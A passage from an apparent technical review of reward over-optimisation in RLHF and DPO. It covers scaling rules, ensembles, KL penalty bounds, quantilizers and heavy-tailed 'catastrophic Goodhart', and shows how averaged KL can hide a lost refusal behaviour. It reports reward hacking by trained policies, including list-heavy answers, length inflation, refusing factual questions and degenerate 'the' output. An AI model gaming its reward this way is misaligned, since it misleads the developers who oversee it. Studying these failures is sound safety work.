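Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policy showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO. The two findings are compatible because in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

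A small example from the paper shows how over-optimisation can happen without a reward model. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third. If the reference policy writes the first two equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also does so. A policy that writes each of them half the time has the lowest loss, and so does one that writes each 0.1% of the time and the third response 99.8% of the time. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would have to write the third response during training, and the reward model and the KL penalty would both apply to it. DPO uses only the responses in the dataset, so its loss stays the same however much probability moves to the third response.

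Correcting DPO for length changed the curve but did not remove over-optimisation, so the policies were exploiting more than length. Another remedy is to weight the comparisons so that the fixed dataset better resembles what the current policy would write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that, even with a small $\beta$, this kept the KL divergence low and avoided over-optimisation, as judged by a learned reward model.

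### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* under which the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget $K$ or the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, whichever is smaller.

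They derive it from a model in which a policy picks one response from a large collection. The gold rewards of the responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy picks a relevant response independently of the rewards, while the trained policy picks one using the comparisons.

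The KL budget sets one limit on the gain. For any positive number $t$, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same square root as before.

The data set another limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Combining the two limits gives

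$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A policy can get close to this. If labellers compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes no more than $M$ comparisons, their labels give the complete ranking, and the policy can pick the best relevant response. For large budgets, the result follows the same formula with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ as the data term, and its value is smaller by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels give the same kind of growth.

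To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed policy, varied $n$ in best-of-$n$, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The curve also fitted the larger proxies well. When random noise changed a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

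Very slow growth with data is therefore well supported, but its exact form is less certain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better when the labels were exact. Every dataset also had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

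Under this rule, a developer's KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the budget is smaller, the policy improves less than the data would allow, while a larger budget only adds a risk of over-optimisation. A developer who went from 10,000 to a million comparisons could raise the budget by about 4.6 nats, which would increase the achievable gain by roughly a fifth.

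The rule does not give a specific number of nats. With 300,000 comparisons and every response relevant to every prompt, the upper limit stops growing at a budget of 13.3 nats and the guaranteed gain at 6.7. If only 1% of responses are relevant, these fall to 8.7 and 2.0, and developers cannot directly measure that percentage. Aouad and colleagues simulated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses rather than training policies, and PPO uses up divergence much faster than reweighting does.

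The derivation also explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the construction that gets close to the limit, the proxy gives an average score to every response that nobody compared, so a larger budget neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models extrapolate, and they mistakenly give some unfamiliar responses very high scores.

### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each one's mistakes harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like Gao and colleagues' with five small reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They scored each response by the five models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In some experiments they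 also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, there was no over-optimisation when the ensemble used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, and the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Using the plain average still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With PPO, ensembles only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final gold reward considerably. Even if the penalty alone only stops training early, a small one can be enough to prevent over-optimisation when the reward model is harder to exploit.

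Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but their scores for the responses of optimised policies differed, especially between pretraining runs. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs also worked better. In one best-of-$n$ test on summaries, the responses they selected beat those of the unoptimised policy 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85% for single reward models.

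Some reward hacking survived in every ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only 8% of responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All members of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

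Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would result from averaging over every reward model the same procedure could produce. This averages out independent errors but leaves shared ones. For example, if the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance of the error by 40%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges. Adding correlated judges provides less information than the number of votes suggests, and a search for high scores can exploit the error they share.

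The type of error may explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human labellers with language models, found that random label noise caused most of the over-optimisation in its best-of-$n$ tests. Random noise tends to cause different errors in different reward models, but a bias that people share will affect every reward model trained on their choices.

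### A gold reward model is not a person

Most of these curves use a learned model as the gold reward, and that model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about the sponge, the best of 30,000 responses by proxy score was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging passing vehicles. The gold reward model gave it 0.55, a higher score than it gave the correct answer, "A sponge". When a policy is far from the reference, a change in gold reward may partly reflect the gold model's errors rather than a change in quality.

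Proxy and gold models also tend to share errors, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two judges, one a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and the other a general language model not trained on those data. The language model detected more reward hacking. Gao and colleagues also used labels that had no noise or bias relative to the gold reward, unlike people's choices. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

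Tests with human data support the general shape. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare summaries from policies optimised to different degrees against one of their reward models. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the higher-scoring summaries less. Lambert describes a similar test by Bai and colleagues, who split human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

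The specific numbers are less likely to hold for human judges. Where the peak falls depends on the reward model, the data and the training method, and no experiment here measures this for a current model judged by people. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict how much people will benefit when a policy is optimised slightly against a proxy. This method needs no gold model, but small amounts of optimisation reveal little about where the decline begins.

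Average scores can hide serious failures even when the gold model is reasonably good. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of test pairs, and with language models from other developers on 85% to 87%. By their scores, the Llama policy trained against a Llama reward model improved during training. But when Wang and colleagues asked the trained policy 300 separate factual questions, it left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Its share of correct answers fell from 35% before training to 2% after.

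## What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty when they trained the Llama policy that stopped answering factual questions. A limit on KL divergence rules out some changes to a policy and permits others, and we can work out most of the boundary between them exactly.

### The argument for the penalty

The case for the penalty rests on three premises:

1. The reward model is accurate on the responses that the reference policy usually writes.
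2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy writes mostly the same responses.
3. Responses that the reference policy rarely writes, on which the reward model may be badly wrong, stay rare.

If all three hold, the reward model's errors barely affect the average score, so a gain in proxy reward is mostly a gain in gold reward.

Accuracy near the reference policy is an empirical matter, and one of Razin and colleagues' reward models was little better than chance there.

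For very small divergences, the premise about similar responses can be proved. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. If the reward model's score is never off by more than 1 point in either direction, its average error can then change by at most 0.2 points. The limit reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so it rules nothing out at Ziegler and colleagues' much higher target of 8 nats.

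The premise that rare responses stay rare fails even at tiny divergences, because a small absolute change in probability can be a very large relative one. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model, a policy can raise the probability of an event from one in a million to about 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times the original.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. For a single prompt, define

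$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Solving the same equation for the reward gives the formula behind DPO.

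For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

In the earlier example, the short response starts out nine times as likely as the long one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.22 points multiplies the long response's odds by $e^{2.2}\approx 9$, so the best policy produces the two responses equally often. A lead of 1 point multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

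The reward error needed to make a rare response common therefore grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose all ordinary responses have the same score, and the reward model overrates one kind of response that the reference policy produces once in a million responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 1.4 points makes this kind of response as common as all the others together. If it were a thousand times rarer, an error of 2.1 points would be enough.

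The solution also shows when weakening the penalty begins to do harm. Differentiating the average gold reward of $\pi^*$ with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r,\,r^*)$$

As the penalty weakens, gold reward rises as long as proxy and gold scores have positive covariance across responses sampled from $\pi^*$, and it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. A reward model that is accurate near the reference policy therefore guarantees that gold reward rises at first, but not how far. $\beta$ only determines where along this path the policy stops, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping.

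### What a KL budget permits

Suppose an event has probability $q$ under the reference policy, and training raises it to $p$. The cheapest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every response in the event by the same factor, and to scale down everything else evenly. The cost is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76% requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The table gives the highest probability an event can reach under various KL limits.

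| KL budget | One in a thousand under the reference | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

In most of these cases, making an event a thousand times rarer under the reference model lowers the highest probability it can reach within the KL budget by much less than half. A budget in the range that Ziegler and colleagues used therefore cannot, by itself, guarantee that any particular rare behaviour stays rare.

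These figures are worst cases. Training reaches them only if the reward model gives the event a much higher reward and the policy samples it. With a fixed policy, an event with a probability of one in a million would occur about twice in a run of two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues. But training changes the policy, and rare behaviour can become more likely in stages, as with the answers that grow steadily longer.

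### Capping the ratio itself

Best-of-$n$ sampling with $n=60{,}000$ also has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, but it can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to just under 6% at most. It has to return one of the responses it drew, and this is the chance that 60,000 draws include the event.

Mroueh's proof of the KL bound shows where the difference comes from. It assigns each response a rank $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses that the response outscores. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. The average logarithm of this density is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, the figure that Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence. Tied scores can only make the true divergence smaller. According to Mroueh, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) first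 showed that this figure is an upper limit, under the stricter assumption that no two responses have the same score.

Best-of-$n$ therefore cannot make any response more than $n$ times as probable as before. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. The policy that raises the rare event to 76% makes it 760,000 times as probable, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 13.5.

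*Rényi divergences* fill the space between these two limits. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha = 2$, it is the logarithm of the average probability ratio and is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

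| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, at most 10 nats | 15% |
| Best of 60,000 (KL divergence of about 10 nats) | 6% |
| Largest ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 | 2.2% |

The idea of capping the probability ratio predates RLHF for language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the main property, that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as probable as in the base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base distribution and can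 raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000, whereas a limit of 4.6 nats on the KL divergence alone would allow the same event a probability of up to 38%.

The cap guarantees a limit on the average harm that the proxy reward does not measure. If this hidden harm averages 0.001 points per action in the base distribution, it averages at most 0.1 points under the top-1% quantilizer. The guarantee holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful. But it requires a limit on each action's hidden benefit, because large hidden benefits from some actions could otherwise offset large hidden harms from others in the base distribution's average. Carey proves that without such a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

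Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, they achieved higher true reward than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the demonstrations in two, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. A cap on the ratio limits the damage from a bad proxy, but the policy may still gain nothing from optimising it.

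### Heavy-tailed error

How much harm a rare response can do to the average score depends on how large the reward model's errors get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as gold reward plus an error, $r=r^*+X$, and ask what happens when $X$ is heavy-tailed. This means that for every $a>0$, however small,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(X>t)=\infty$$

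An error with $P(X>t)=1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed and exceeds 1,000 one time in a million. Errors that follow a bell curve, or whose probability falls off exponentially, are light-tailed.

Their first theorem is that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, other distributions exist with as high an average as one likes and as small a KL divergence as one likes. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, since values above the threshold are larger than $t$. The cost is roughly

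$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this for the $1/t^2$ tail with $c=10$. With this tail, values above a threshold $t$ average $2t$, so the mean rises by about 20, double the guaranteed amount. The last column gives the largest possible rise for the same KL divergence if the error is normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

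| Threshold | Share of outputs moved above it | KL cost | Rise in mean, $1/t^2$ tail | Largest rise, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 20 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 20 | 0.017 |

The last column reflects the second theorem. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how far its average can move from the reference value, and this distance goes to zero as the divergence does. For a bell curve, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh extends it to somewhat heavier, nearly exponential tails by adding a term proportional to the KL divergence.

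The closed-form solution is undefined when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the constant $Z$, the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is then infinite however large $\beta$ is. For any policy there is another with a higher penalised reward, so the objective has no best policy.

The third theorem extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. A language model generates a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its score, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution. The divergence between the new and original policies' response distributions then equals the divergence between their score distributions.

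Kwa and colleagues combine these results for the case where gold reward is light-tailed and error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more gold reward than that policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

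The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result, since average gold reward returns to its starting level and does not fall below it. But this relies on gold reward being light-tailed. KL divergence puts essentially no limit on the average of anything heavy-tailed, as noted in the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online version of the work. If a few very rare responses do enormous damage, a policy can cause unlimited average harm with almost no KL divergence.

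### From existence to training

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\beta$, proxy reward and KL divergence will more likely both grow without limit, in which case gold reward may grow too. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence, because a policy at the cap can score higher by using its divergence to exploit rare, extreme reward errors instead of to improve ordinary responses.

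Two more of their theorems replace the KL penalty with a simpler model of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy score is above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average gold reward returns to its original level, because an extremely high proxy score almost always comes from an extreme error and an ordinary gold reward. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward grows without limit.

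Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated best-of-$n$ sampling. They drew gold rewards and errors from known distributions, usually giving gold reward twice the standard deviation of the error, and raised $n$ to 65,536. With bell-curve errors, gold reward kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked when $n$ was around 100 or 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably. So although best-of-$n$ strictly limits how common a rare error can become, it does not ensure that raising $n$ increases gold reward.

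Kwa and colleagues also ran PPO on a language model with 1 billion parameters. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as the gold reward, plus an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training code adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text but overused "the". Later, it wrote little except "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

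In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a learned reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to a power. The eighth power turns scores of 2 and 3 into 256 and 6,561. A larger, unaltered reward model supplied the gold reward. Gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

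Part of that difference may come from the strength of the penalties. Zhang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 1 for every order. A policy's Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than its KL divergence, so at the same $\beta$ the Rényi penalty is at least as strong as the KL penalty. The experiment still isolates one weakness of the KL-penalised objective. Raising scores to a power completely changes the best policy under a KL penalty, even though the order of the scores stays the same and best-of-$n$ would pick the same responses as before.

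Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the average proxy reward for many heavy-tailed rewards. The proof requires the tail to fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, which excludes power laws such as $1/t^2$. Capping the factor by which any response's probability can increase works for power laws too, provided the average reward under the reference policy is finite. If no response becomes more than 100 times as probable, the average of a reward that is never negative can rise at most a hundredfold.

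### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues' positive theorem about the KL penalty states that if gold reward and error are both light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then average gold reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The result also needs error to be independent of gold reward. The closed-form solution shows why, because its factor splits in two:

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

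If gold reward and error are independent, the two factors act separately, and the policy improves gold reward as much as it would without error. If gold reward is normally distributed, its average rises by its variance divided by $\beta$. The error only adds to the divergence. The paper's own proof is circular because its last step assumes the infinite limit, but this factorisation proves the result whenever both tails fall faster than any exponential.

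Independence is a demanding condition. It would mean that knowing how good a response is tells us nothing about how far the reward model misjudges it. The online discussion calls this assumption "pretty unrealistic" and adds that no obvious weaker version will do. For example, it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of gold reward. Suppose gold reward follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model is exactly right except for responses with gold rewards between −1 and 1, where it makes bell-curve errors with a variance of 4. The highest proxy scores then nearly all belong to these middling responses. As selection becomes stricter, average gold reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same.)

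Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When gold reward and error jointly follow bell curves, selecting for a proxy score above a high threshold $m$ gives an average gold reward of about

$$m\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

This fraction is always positive if gold reward varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, and tends to be largest for the worst responses, the fraction can be negative. With variances of 1 for gold reward and 4 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, gold reward falls by a quarter of a point for every point that proxy reward rises. Under a KL penalty, the change in gold reward is the numerator divided by $\beta$, so it has the same sign as the fraction. Light tails therefore do not guarantee improvement. The model also cannot reproduce the rise and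 fall in the experiments, because gold reward moves in the same direction at every value of $\beta$.

Heavy-tailed errors can do more harm when they depend on gold reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where gold reward is low, and selection drives gold reward to its minimum. Surprisingly, gold reward falls faster here when the error's tail is lighter. How errors depend on gold reward can therefore matter as much as how large the extreme errors are.

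Kwa and colleagues think gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the reward model's error was not independent of the gold reward. Responses with high error may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light-tailed errors, but they allow that OpenAI's may have had heavy-tailed ones. Mroueh derives an upper bound on gold reward that allows for a decline, but the derivation assumes that the reward model's overestimate grows in proportion to a KL divergence, which is close to assuming the result.

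### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was about 2.6 points above average, but its probability under Llama was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only 0.026 points, so the penalty would work as intended, at least for this response.

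The tests are consistent with light tails but cannot prove them. A kind of response that Llama writes once in a million samples has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 16,000, yet a KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make it common. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because extreme errors and extreme gold rewards could cancel out. A reward model with a limited input length has a highest possible score, so strictly it cannot be heavy-tailed. What matters is whether its scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to values large enough to dominate the average.

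Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack one. The policy generated token sequences that were fed directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, extreme scores became more common than in a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. This set-up is far from ordinary RLHF. It also measures the tail under the attacking policy, whereas Kwa and colleagues' theorems concern the tail under the reference policy.

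Developers might notice heavy-tailed errors during training. A commenter on the online version argued that a policy can learn to exploit extreme rewards only if it receives some, and that these would stand out as outliers. In response, the post now describes such policies as "difficult" instead of "impossible" to detect from their actions alone. Its reply was that future training methods might optimise for rewards the policy has never received, or do so in ways people cannot inspect. For current RLHF, logging the highest rewards is an easy safeguard against this failure.

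Developers can also clip the reward or pass it through a bounded function, which rules out heavy tails. This does little harm if extreme scores are mostly errors, but it introduces a new error where those scores are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if all large losses reduced its reward by the same amount.

Unlimited optimisation can be unsafe even when the true reward is bounded. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes does much worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's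 capability by the right amount prevents this and still produces something valuable. Their agent simply picks the highest-scoring policy, with no reference policy. The result therefore supports limiting optimisation in general, but doesn't establish whether KL divergence is a good way to measure the limit.

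## Why a divergence over whole outputs can miss safety-critical behaviour

Safety-critical behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, involves few prompts and often only a few tokens of each reply. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while such behaviour changes completely. This makes it a poor measure of safety, though a KL penalty may still give rare behaviour some protection.

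### Three averages that hide a large change

| Averaged over | Change in behaviour | KL where the change happens | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Harmful replies to a prompt rise from 0.1% to 5% | log ratio of 3.9 on each harmful reply | 0.15 nats |
| Prompts | Refusals fall from 99% to 1% on the 1% of prompts that are dangerous | 4.5 nats on each dangerous prompt | 0.045 nats |
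| Tokens | One token decides between refusing and complying in a 500-token reply | 4.5 nats at that token | 0.009 nats per token |

In the first row, each harmful reply has become 50 times as probable, but only 5% of replies are harmful:

$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999}=0.196-0.048\approx0.15$$

Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the policy now answers 50 harmfully instead of one.

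In the second row, the policy has completely reversed its behaviour on dangerous prompts and is unchanged on all others. If developers hold the average divergence at 8 nats, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, this reversal accounts for less than 0.6% of that average.

The third row depends on how KL divergence adds up over a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of how reinforcement learning changes individual tokens, proves that the divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens:

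$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The sum includes the full 4.5 nats from the deciding token, which become hard to see only when the sum is divided by the length of the reply. Some training logs report a mean over tokens, including those in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026). The reversal on dangerous prompts would add about 0.00009 nats to a mean over both prompts and tokens. Developers would see the reversal far more easily if they logged the KL divergence per whole reply and kept dangerous prompts separate.

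### What a fixed penalty does on each prompt

We can infer little from these averages about what a fixed penalty does during training. The objective is a sum over prompts, and each prompt's term contains both its reward and its penalty. If a prompt makes up 1% of the data, the factor of 0.01 multiplies both, so it doesn't change the balance between them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore derives the best policy with the prompt held fixed. In principle, the penalty protects rare prompts as much as common ones.

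The penalty also counts a change at the deciding token in full. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward arrives at the end of the reply and the penalty applies at every token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 4.5-nat change at one token subtracts 0.45 points from the reward, whether the reply has 50 tokens or 500. If the training code divides by length, it normally divides both the reward and the penalty, so their balance within a reply stays the same.

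What matters is how far the reward model prefers the harmful reply, divided by $\beta$. By the odds rule from the previous section, a policy that starts at 1% harmful replies ends up here:

| Reward lead of the harmful reply | Harmful replies, $\beta=0.1$ | Harmful replies, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 6.9% |

If the reward model scores the refusal higher, the best policy refuses even more often than the reference does. The penalty therefore matters most where the reward model is wrong. The combined reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, for example, was wrong on a quarter of jailbreak prompts.

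The penalty also doesn't depend on how serious a change is. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to 60% adds 2.1 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.21 points at a $\beta$ of 0.1, whether the new replies contain dangerous instructions or just an extra heading. A harmless change of style can be penalised far more. If it adds 0.02 nats at every token of a 500-token reply, the total is 10 nats, more than twice the divergence from cutting a refusal rate from 99% to 1%.

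Capping the average divergence leads to the same kind of policy as penalising it, because the best policy under a cap is also the best policy for some fixed penalty weight $\beta$ shared by all prompts. Being rare does not make dangerous prompts less protected, but meeting the cap is no evidence that the model still refuses them.

### When prompts share the same weights

The cancellation assumes that training can set the policy's behaviour on each prompt separately. In a real model, the same weights produce every reply, so training on common prompts can also change the replies to rare ones.

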